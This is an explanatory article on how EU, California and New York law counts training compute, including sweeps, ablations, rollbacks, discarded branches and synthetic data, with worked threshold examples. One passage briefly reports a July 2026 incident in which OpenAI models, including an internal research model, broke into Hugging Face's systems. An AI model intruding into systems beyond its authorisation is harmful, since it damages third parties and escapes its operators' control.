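# Do experiments, failed runs and ablations count toward an AI model's legal training compute?

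## What work happens outside the final training run, and why does the law's count matter?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Three laws use that number to identify the models whose developers have special safety duties: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). Each sets a compute threshold, a number of operations above which the law presumes or declares that a model is covered.

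To compare a model with a compute threshold, a developer has to decide which compute to count. Before releasing a model, a developer trains many others. It trains small models to test ideas, restarts large ones after a crash, and drops some versions halfway. The compute used for all of this is development compute. How much of it counts toward the released model's training compute depends on the rule in force.

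### Runs, operations and the usual estimate

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called an architecture. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as exposing the model to a large amount of data while adapting its parameters. For a language model, the data is mostly text, cut into tokens (whole words or pieces of words). In each training step, the model predicts the next token, and software measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A training run is a long series of these steps and ends with a set of weights.

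An operation is one addition or multiplication. Most operations in AI training act on floating-point numbers, the computer's format for numbers with a fractional part, hence the name FLOP. A count of operations is easy to confuse with a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second; a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand of these chips a year. Real training would take longer, because chips run well below their top speed.

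For most language models there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six comes from the work per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out the correction takes about twice as much again. The shortcut suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept it as one way to make the estimate and apply it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

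6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The guidelines also allow compute to be calculated from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. By this method, an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s at half of peak speed used about 10^23 FLOP.

For a run that goes smoothly, estimates based on chip-hours and on token counts should roughly agree. They can differ when work is repeated, because chip-hours include steps that the engineers later threw away, while a count of the tokens behind the finished weights does not. With either method, someone must first decide which runs to include.

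### From the first experiments to the released model

A frontier training run costs too much to repeat several times, so developers experiment mostly at small scale. The Commission's guidelines describe the large pre-training run as one that "may take place after smaller experimental training runs". An experiment here means a run made to learn something, whose own weights do not enter the released model.

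Developers run some of their earliest experiments to fit scaling laws. A team trains a family of small models with different numbers of parameters and tokens, plots the loss of each against its compute, and fits a curve to the points. The team extends the curve to forecast the loss of a run thousands of times larger, which helps it decide how to split a budget between a bigger model and more data. The relationship between compute and loss is well established. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs clearly tend to reach lower loss. Once the developer has a forecast and has chosen a model size, it has no further use for the small models.

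Developers also need to choose training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. A rate that is too high can ruin a run, and one that is too low wastes computing time. In a hyperparameter sweep, a team launches a set of runs that differ only in such settings and keeps the values from the best one. The final run uses these few numbers, stored in a configuration file, from start to finish, but the team doesn't copy any weights into it.

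An ablation removes or changes one ingredient, such as a type of layer or a source of data, and measures the effect. Often the staff learn that a new idea did not help, and they leave it out of the final run. Such an experiment can influence the released model a good deal without leaving anything in it that an outsider could identify.

Experiments in choosing data contribute more directly to the released model. A developer may train several small proxy models on different mixtures, say one with more computer code and one with more scientific text, and use the best mixture as the recipe for the released model. In another method, a small model scores documents and software keeps those with high scores. The scoring model's weights don't become part of the released model, but its scores determine which texts that model trains on, without anyone having to interpret the results. Synthetic data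 contributes even more directly, because text generated by a model becomes training data itself. Generating it requires only the prediction step, about two operations per parameter per token, and developers usually generate more than they keep.

The large pre-training run comes next and gives the model its general abilities. It can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips work in lockstep, so one faulty part can halt all of them. The software therefore saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume, at regular intervals. If it saves one every 1,000 steps and a chip fails 800 steps after the last save, the cluster has to repeat those 800 steps.

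A rollback looks similar from the outside, but engineers choose it. The loss may shoot up and fail to come down, or someone may find a bug. The team then returns to an earlier checkpoint, changes a setting or skips some data, and resumes training. The abandoned steps changed the parameters at the time, but the released weights descend from the earlier checkpoint, so only what the engineers learned from those steps survives. If the problem is more serious, the developer may end the run for good. An aborted run may leave only a lesson, or it may leave a checkpoint that becomes the starting point of a later model, in which case its computation does contribute to released weights.

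Post-training continues from the pre-trained weights, and its results go directly into the released model. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This stage used to take little compute. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually used around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate of about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the split between pre-training and post-training might be changing. Post-training also involves its own sweeps and ablations, as well as helper models such as a reward model, which grades the main model's answers during reinforcement learning.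 Those grades guide the updates to the main model, but the reward model's own weights are not part of the released model.

Finally, a team may train several versions, or branches, from one checkpoint, perhaps with different data or a different reinforcement learning recipe, and release only the best. The discarded branches share all their training up to that checkpoint with the released model, and their later training serves only as a comparison. But developers sometimes average the weights of several branches into a single model, and then every branch in the average has contributed weights. Whether a branch was only an experiment or became part of the final model can therefore depend on a decision the team makes only after training it.

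### The two thresholds and what they trigger

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They concede that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that it tracks capability, is easy to calculate, and is available before anyone can test the finished model. Models above the threshold can then be checked more closely.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can contest the presumption but carries the burden of proof. The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in the European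 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and count both integer and floating-point operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer of a model above the threshold to publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Such a developer must also publish and follow a safety framework if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California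 Makeover* (2026). The text of New York's amended act on the New York State Senate website uses the same threshold. From January 1, 2027, the act will require frontier developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

More models are near the EU threshold than near the other one. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Erben and colleagues had already recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they thought the lower figure would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

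### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company trains a research model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and never releases it. One question is whether the research model itself creates legal duties for the company. Another is whether its 5 × 10^23 FLOP count toward the training compute of the model that the company does release.

The first question, whether the AI Act covers a model used only internally, has had more public attention. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises it in connection with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model that the company used only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has an exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping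 activities before they are placed on the market". This exception does not answer the second question, because it concerns which models the Act covers and does not mention how to add up the compute of a covered model. A legislator could consistently exempt a prototype from every duty and still count its operations toward its successor's total.

Whether a law counts experiments and failed runs can decide whether it applies to a model. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, pre-training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training adds 4 × 10^23, for a total of 9.4 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. The company also used 5 × 10^23 on sweeps, ablations and proxy models, and another 4 × 10^23 on a rollback and a discarded branch. Including these brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25. The model's weights and capabilities are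 the same under either count, but only the larger total triggers the EU's presumption and the duty to notify. The same could happen in California or New York at ten times the scale.

For a model far above or below a threshold, counting experiments and failed runs makes little difference to whether the law applies. The total can still matter above the EU threshold, because if a provider argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission plans to consider, among other things, how far the total exceeds 10^25.

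Timing makes this harder, because the Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins, since that is when they allocate the chips. By then most of the small experiments are over, and a company with good records can calculate how much compute they used. The crashes, rollbacks and discarded branches are still to come, so a provider whose planned total is just below the threshold would need to know beforehand whether they count. Erben and colleagues found no scientific consensus on which activities belong in "cumulative compute", so for now the provider has to rely on the legal texts and what regulators have written about them.

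## What does EU guidance count, and what does it leave out?

Article 51(2) of the AI Act applies the threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used" for a model's training, but no article defines that phrase. The closest thing to a definition is in recital 111, a paragraph of the Act's preamble. Under this recital, the cumulative amount covers activities and methods that are meant to make the model more capable "prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

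The recital's examples include no experiments or failed runs, and its wording supports arguments both for and against counting them. A developer runs a hyperparameter sweep to get a better model, so the sweep could count as an activity intended to enhance the model's capabilities. The recital does not require the activity to succeed, so an abandoned run could count too. However, Article 51(2) concerns the training of one particular model, and a sweep trains other models. All three examples in the recital also contribute directly to the released model, by changing its weights or supplying data that it learns from. Excluding experiments and failed runs seems to fit the article better, but the text alone doesn't settle the question.

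### The general rule

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give its interpretation in Annex A.1, which opens with two definitions of training compute. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model.

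The narrower definition applies at a lower threshold. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A developer near that figure counts only the steps that adjusted the model's own weights. This clearly excludes sweeps and ablations, which adjust the weights of other models. It also excludes generating synthetic data, which adjusts no weights. A developer near 10^25 FLOP has to use the wider definition, and the rest of the annex covers what that includes.

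The Commission did not try to list everything that counts, because training methods vary widely and change quickly. Its general rule is that providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This differs slightly from recital 111, which considers what an activity was meant to do rather than what the compute did. Under the Commission's rule, a run that contributed nothing does not count, whatever the developer intended. A useful ablation does count, because it changed how the developer designed the model. Taken alone, the general rule would include a good deal of experimental work, and a provider would need a specific exclusion to leave it out.

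Under the Commission's guidance, if a model trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, the provider has to count the compute from the forward passes (prediction steps) that generated it, including those for data the provider threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to select the best 10.

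Discarded samples can take more compute than the training they lead to. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6. If the generating model and the trained model are the same size, and the developer keeps a fraction r of the generated tokens, then

generation compute ÷ training compute on the kept tokens ≈ 2 ÷ (6 × r) = 1 ÷ (3r)

At r = 0.1, generation takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training on what is left.

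That can be enough to put a model over the threshold. The company in the earlier example had a model with 100 billion parameters and a total of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it had used a model of the same size to generate 4 trillion tokens, and included a tenth of them in its 15 trillion training tokens, generation would have taken 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting all of it would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Counting only the share for the tokens it kept would bring the total to about 9.5 × 10^24.

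If a provider merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from weights it already has, the compute that trained those weights also belongs in the total. The compute used to train a branch therefore counts if the team averages that branch into the final model.

### The exclusions

The European Commission gives six examples of compute that providers need not include, and warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

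One exclusion in the EU guidance covers compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody may be able to tell such data apart from other public data. The wording sets no condition on who generated the data, so read literally, a provider could publish its own synthetic dataset and leave out the compute that produced it. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept that.

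Two exclusions cover the training of other models used to develop the new one. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, often larger, model called the parent or teacher. The new model's total excludes the compute used to train the parent, however large. It also excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning. The compute used to generate training text with the parent, or to score the new model's answers with a reward model, probably counts under the general rule because it contributes to the new model's capabilities, although the Commission does not mention it.

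Providers may also leave out "purely diagnostic processes", such as model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The word "purely" could matter if a team fine-tunes the model on transcripts from red-teaming, because the exercise has then produced training data as well as a diagnosis.

EU guidance excludes the compute used to recompute activations, which are the intermediate results of a forward pass. The training software needs them again when it calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, but it can save memory by deleting them and calculating them a second time. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8, but the model learns nothing extra from it. A provider that estimates compute from chip-hours must use a utilisation figure that leaves out this repeated work.

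### "Only through lessons learnt by humans"

The sixth exclusion covers most of developers' experimental work. A provider need not count compute that enhances the model's capabilities "only through lessons learnt by humans". The European Commission's two examples are "exploratory research projects that result in more efficient training techniques" and failed experiments in generating synthetic data, where the developer discards the results.

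The Commission concedes in this wording that such compute improves the model. It leaves the compute out of the total because the improvement comes through staff, who learn from the results and make better decisions, and no weights or data pass from the experiment into the released model. Runs made to fit a scaling law seem to be a clear case, and ablations are nearly as clear.

The best reading is that an ordinary hyperparameter sweep does not count toward training compute, although it fits the Commission's two examples of excluded compute poorly. A sweep for one particular model is hardly exploratory research, and it produces a learning rate, not a training technique. But the examples are only illustrative, and the general phrase still describes what usually happens in a sweep, which is that people read the results and choose a setting.

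A reasonable objection is that a team that trains 20 small models to find the best learning rate needed all 20, just as the developer in the Commission's example needed 100 samples to get 10. If necessity justifies counting the 90 discarded samples, it should also justify counting the 19 losing runs. The answer has to be that the 10 samples become training data, while the 20 runs produce only a setting that someone has chosen. That distinction is workable, but it assumes that the runs contribute nothing else to the final model and that a human does the learning. It is harder to defend when software picks the winner and no one studies the results, as can happen with proxy models and automated research.

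The example of failed experiments in synthetic data raises a different difficulty, because failed experiments can be hard to tell apart from discarded samples, which have their own rule. Suppose a company tries ten recipes for synthetic data, generates 400 billion tokens with each, and trains on the output of the best one. It could call the other nine failed experiments and count only the compute for the one it used. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could treat all ten as a single selection from 4 trillion tokens and count everything. If the generating model has 100 billion parameters, the company would add 8 × 10^22 FLOP under the first description and 8 × 10^23 under the second, the same gap that decided the earlier example. The company has the better argument if its staff compared small test batches and then produced the training data separately,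 but a weaker one if a program scored all 4 trillion tokens and kept the top tenth.

### How the wording changed in 2025

An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, dealt with experiments more directly. In this working paper, which opened for comment in April 2025, the AI Office interpreted recital 111 as covering activities that are part of a model's training or feed directly into it. It therefore excluded activities carried out before the large pre-training run, including research and development, prototyping and testing, smaller test runs, and hyperparameter tuning. It also excluded methods that improve a model only while people are using it.

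The consultation closed on May 22. The European Commission showed a version of the guidelines to the member states on June 30 and published them on July 18. The published version no longer included the list of named activities or the cut-off at the start of pre-training.

The Commission says it considered the responses and advice from experts at its Joint Research Centre, but it does not link this change to either. It does explain another revision. It raised the rule of thumb for general-purpose models from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation paper to 10^23 because several of its reference models came from academic or non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. Annex A.1 gives no such explanation about experiments.

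The Commission more likely deleted the cut-off because it did not work well than because it no longer wanted a blanket exemption for tuning and test runs. Developers can generate synthetic data before pre-training starts, and recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things that count. A cut-off at the start of pre-training therefore treats the same work differently depending on when it is done. Under the July text, timing matters less than what the compute contributed to the model. Early work counts if it supplied data or weights, and later work can be excluded if it only informed the developer's staff.

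An ordinary hyperparameter sweep probably doesn't count under either version. In April, a provider could have pointed to the words "hyperparameter tuning" to exclude it, but now has to rely on a general phrase.

Part of the earlier distinction remains in footnote 5 of the guidelines. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and the footnote places small experimental runs before that point. This supports leaving them out of the count, since work done before a model exists is hard to call part of its training. But the footnote isn't decisive, because the Commission uses the lifecycle mainly to determine how long duties such as documentation and risk assessment last. Annex A.1 also counts some work that comes before the lifecycle begins, such as training the weights that the new model starts from.

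The lifecycle matters more for work done after pre-training begins. In April the AI Office proposed to treat a large modification by the same company as a distinct model. The final guidelines instead treat everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. To exclude a discarded branch's compute, the provider therefore cannot argue that the branch came before the lifecycle and has to show that only people learned from it.

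The guidance also affects models that a provider keeps training after release. The Commission tells providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which includes its time on the market. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore exceed the threshold a year later through updates. A provider might argue that recital 111 covers only activities "prior to deployment", and the guidelines do not resolve this apparent conflict.

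### The Joint Research Centre's expert study

The study for the Joint Research Centre reaches much the same result on experiments by a different route. It came from a pool of 15 external experts who advised the Commission between September 2024 and June 2025, and it represents only its authors' views. Erben and colleagues call their approach "inclusionary by default", but it is less broad than that name suggests, because the default covers only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final deployed model. The Commission uses nearly the same words in its narrower definition, which applies to models without systemic risk.

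Under the study's test for doubtful cases, a computation counts if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state.

The second question brings in compute that a count of training steps alone would miss. Erben and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system that learned Go by playing against itself. To choose each move in training, the system searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on that move took only about 10^11 FLOP. The search results were useful because they matched the system's level of play at that moment, and they would have been much less useful to another model. The search therefore counts, even though it took around 500 times as much compute as the updates.

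The answer to both questions is no for a hyperparameter sweep. It updates models other than the final one, and its results do not depend on the final model's current state, as that model usually does not exist yet. Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded branches and counting only the compute spent on the final training run. Their annex lists "discarded branches or failed experiments" among the things developers should typically exclude.

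They reason that experimental branches contribute more to the field's general progress than to any one model, much as a new model benefits from earlier published work. This is persuasive for research into new training methods, but less so for a sweep that a company runs to tune one model and never publishes, because only that model benefits. The rule about parameter updates is a firmer basis for the same advice because it does not depend on who benefits.

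The study and the guidelines differ most over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it whenever other models could reuse the data, because such data is much like human-written text. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which includes synthetic data generation in training compute. The Commission follows the recital and counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards.

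The study and the Commission also differ on combined models. When a developer builds a new model from several existing ones, for example by using them as the starting point for a larger architecture, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest of them. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the weights that go into the new model.

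| Work | AI Office, April 2025 | European Commission, July 2025 | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test runs and hyperparameter tuning | Out, by name | Not named; out if only humans learn from them | Out |
| Generating private synthetic data | In | In, with discarded samples | Out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | No separate rule | Out | Out if other models could reuse the data |
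| Training a reward model | Not addressed | Out | Out if its weights stay fixed while it is in use |
| Branches dropped after pre-training | Not addressed | Not named; out if only humans learn from them | Out |
| Models merged into the final one | In | In | In, with any shared base counted once |

On helper models, Erben and colleagues give a reason that the guidelines lack. They argue that even with full records, nobody could say how much of the compute that trained a helper ended up as better data for the main model. Even if researchers could measure the improvement, they would have no reliable way to convert it into a number of operations. Anyone who tried to give an ablation partial credit for a better design would face the same problem.

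### Estimating the total and reporting it

A provider may estimate its training compute by any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. The European Commission allows this because exact figures can be hard to get, especially before training ends. Under the stricter April draft, an approximation was presumed valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

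With the 30% margin, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable even if the true figure is as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The true figure could also be over the threshold for any other estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. The duty to notify depends on the estimate, so a provider in this range can honestly conclude that it has nothing to report. But the margin probably would not protect a provider that knew its total was above 10^25 and got a lower figure by leaving out compute that counts, because the margin comes from the guidelines, while the threshold and the duty to notify are in the Act.

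Erben and colleagues suggested that providers need not track minor activities in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. The 20% comes from their proposal that every provider estimate compute twice, once from hardware use and once from parameters and tokens, and take the geometric mean (the square root of the product). In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which the mean reduces to about 1.18. Erben and colleagues rounded this up to 20%. The Commission did not adopt the double estimate or the 20% rule, and it lets providers choose a single method.

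Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to report it to the Commission through the secure EU SEND platform, giving two significant digits, for instance 2.3 × 10^25. The provider also has to describe how it made the estimate and any approximations it used where it lacked precise information. The Commission does not ask for a list of the runs that the provider left out, although a full description of the method would presumably mention them.

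Excluding experiments matters most when it keeps a model below the threshold. In that case the provider sends no notification and keeps its reasoning in its own files. The European Commission's FAQ explains that providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources, but they only have to give it to the AI Office on request.

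A provider that miscounts its training compute may fail to notify the European Commission when it should. The Commission can then classify the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider. The extra duties for such models apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider may already have been in breach of them for months.

### How much weight the guidelines carry

The guidelines do not bind providers. The European Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it commits to basing its enforcement on the guidelines while assessing each case individually. A provider that leaves out its sweeps and ablations is therefore following the Commission's published position. The court could still read recital 111 more broadly than the Commission does, or more narrowly if, for example, a provider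 challenged the rule on discarded synthetic data.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) described the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), when they appeared, as a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. By May 2026, the guidelines' official page offered the July 2025 text in all 24 EU languages. As of April 2026, the Commission's FAQ covered the thresholds, the two-week deadline and the documentation duties, but not experiments or failed runs.

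The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after the Commission gained the power to impose fines (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A provider may have to defend its compute count long after training ends. Draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under those rules, a provider that excluded an experiment in 2026 would have good reason to keep records of it into the 2030s.

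## What do the California and New York statutes count?

Neither California nor New York appears to have published guidelines on counting compute like the European Commission's. A developer near the 10^26 threshold therefore has to work from the statutes, which will have the same wording once New York's amended act takes effect.

### California's definition

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as "a foundation model that was trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.11(i)). A foundation model has broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible uses. The full text of the law is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

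Under the definition, the quantity "shall include" the compute for the "original training run". It must also include the compute for "any subsequent" changes that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", whether by reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning or through other "material modifications". The act does not mention test models, sweeps, ablations or any other work before the original run, and it has no list of exclusions like the one in the EU guidance.

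Two earlier American texts used a threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying which work counted toward it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, made it a reporting threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined it with a cost of more than $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Under the executive order, it was unclear whether even fine-tuning counted. The list in SB 53 settles the fine-tuning question, which is probably why the Legislature added it. Nothing in the act suggests that legislators considered experiments and decided either way. For a model just below the threshold, whether experiments count can determine whether the law applies.

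### The narrow reading

On a narrow reading of the definition, experiments stay out of the count. The argument has four premises:

1. The threshold applies to the computing that a particular foundation model "was trained using".
2. A sweep or an ablation trains other models.
3. The list of what the count includes refers to one original "run", in the singular, and to later changes.
4. When a legislature lists some kinds of work and omits others, it normally means to leave the others out.

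The word "trained" is the best support for this reading, because the Legislature used a wider word, "development", elsewhere in the act. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, but the Legislature set the threshold by the computing used to train one. The definition of a "frontier developer" also refers to computing power used "to train the frontier model". The word "initiated" in that definition matters mainly for runs that fail.

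The singular "run" is weaker evidence, because statutes commonly use a singular noun to cover the plural. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) paraphrased this provision as covering "original training runs" without comment. But reading "run" as plural would do little to bring a sweep of small test models into a larger model's count. "Original" distinguishes a model's initial training from later modifications to it, and a test model with its own weights has its own original run.

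The same act also provides for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, which "shall include, but not be limited to" three components. The Legislature evidently knew how to mark a list as open, but it did not use those words for the list in its definition of a frontier model.

### The broad reading

Someone who wants experiments to count can argue from the same text:

1. "Shall include" sets a minimum and does not mean "is limited to".
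2. A developer uses its sweeps and ablations to train the released model, because it needed their results to train that model well.
3. The act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", under its section 5(b).
4. Those purposes include tracking the frontier of AI research, and a count that leaves out experiments gives an incomplete picture of how close a developer is to that frontier.

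The premise that "shall include" does not make a list exhaustive is sound. Courts usually treat "include" as introducing examples. The act itself requires that a state report on CalCompute "shall include all of the following elements", and this plainly does not forbid the report from containing anything else. Drafters often add "but not be limited to" out of caution, so the absence of those words from the definition of a frontier model is only weak evidence that its list is exhaustive.

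The argument from purpose is less convincing. A company can get a more capable model out of the same final run by experimenting heavily first, but the finding about tracking the frontier also includes the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In another finding, the Legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and says that "additional legislation may be needed at that time", so it knew that the threshold would miss some models. An instruction to read the act liberally doesn't show that the Legislature wanted a larger count.

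The word "any" supports the broad reading better, at least for experiments in post-training. Suppose a company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, tries 20 reinforcement learning recipes on copies of it at 6 × 10^23 FLOP each, and releases the best result. All 20 trials are literally reinforcement learning that the developer applied to a preceding foundation model. If "any subsequent" reinforcement learning means all of it, the total is 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. If only the winning trial counts, the total is about 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

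### Why the narrow reading is stronger

The narrow reading is stronger, mainly because it doesn't depend on the list being closed. Even if a court agrees that "shall include" sets only a minimum, the list still describes the quantity in the definition, which is the computing that one particular model was trained using. An open list could include other ways of training that model, such as some future stage that is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, but not the training of different models.

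The broad reading therefore covers a sweep only if running the sweep is part of training the released model. That stretches the ordinary meaning of "training" a model. A developer that trains 20 small models to find a learning rate, and then a large one, has trained 21 models. The 19 rejected recipes in the reinforcement learning example are harder to exclude, because their runs started from the same weights as the released model. But each run produced a different model, and the released model was not trained with any of those recipes.

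Counting experiments would also require a rule for assigning their compute to particular models, which the act does not contain. If the results of one ablation shape three later models, the developer could add its compute to all three totals, divide it among them, or assign it to whichever model came first. A legislature that meant to count such work would probably have provided at least the outline of a rule. The original run and later modifications raise this problem much less often because they belong to an identifiable model.

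This reasoning covers ordinary sweeps and ablations, which contribute only information. The act's wording is less clear when an experiment supplies training data or weights to the released model. California has no equivalent of the Commission's rule on private synthetic data, so a developer would have to argue from the word "trained" alone.

### What officials and lawyers have said

No court appears to have ruled on the definition. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53's transparency rules, and only against large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A ruling could also come from an employment case, because the act lets certain employees of frontier developers sue over retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks. If the employer's model was trained with close to 10^26 operations, the company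 could argue that it was not a frontier developer, and the judge would have to decide which compute counts.

A state regulator would have trouble telling on its own whether a developer had left experiments out of its compute count. The transparency report that a developer publishes with a new frontier model covers matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A company that stays below the threshold by leaving out its experiments does not have to publish that report or tell the state how it counted.

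The main legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), doesn't resolve the matter either. Its discussion of the bill's scope restates the 10^26 figure and does not mention experiments. The committee did consider the related problem that more efficient training may lower the compute needed for a dangerous model. Much of what developers gain from experiments is this kind of efficiency. The committee's remedy was to have a state agency recommend new definitions over time, possibly based on capabilities instead of compute. That fits the narrow reading better, since the committee did not suggest that the existing count already included the work behind such gains.

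Lawyers writing about the act have focused on other gaps. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, discusses fine-tuning and distillation. Curl thinks the text seems to count a base model's original training when another company fine-tunes its published weights, so Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. For distillation, Curl suggests that officials may need to add the compute behind a teacher model to its student's total, because a developer could otherwise avoid the law by training a large model and releasing only a smaller model trained to imitate it.

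Curl does not discuss experiments, but the point about distillation is relevant to them. A student model learns directly from its teacher's outputs, while an ablation usually affects the released model only through staff decisions. If counting the teacher's training requires official action, counting an ablation should require at least as much.

### How New York reached the same wording

New York's law originally addressed the question directly, but the state later dropped that provision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), print S. 6953-B, in December 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one that exceeded both 10^26 operations and a "compute cost" of $100 million. Compute cost meant the cost of compute used in "the final training run of a model", at average published US cloud prices when training began. This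 definition clearly excluded sweeps, ablations and earlier failed attempts from the cost.

The strictest duties fell on a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million "in compute costs in aggregate in training frontier models". This aggregate did not include money spent on experiments, because it was a sum of compute costs that each covered only a final training run.

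For most companies the aggregate made no difference, because a single ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million. It mattered for companies that trained only distilled models, because these could qualify as frontier models at a compute cost of just over $5 million. For example, a company might have distilled ten such models, with final runs costing $8 million each, and spent another $50 million on experiments. Its aggregate would have been $80 million, too low to make it a large developer. Counting the experiments would have raised the aggregate to $130 million and made the company a large developer.

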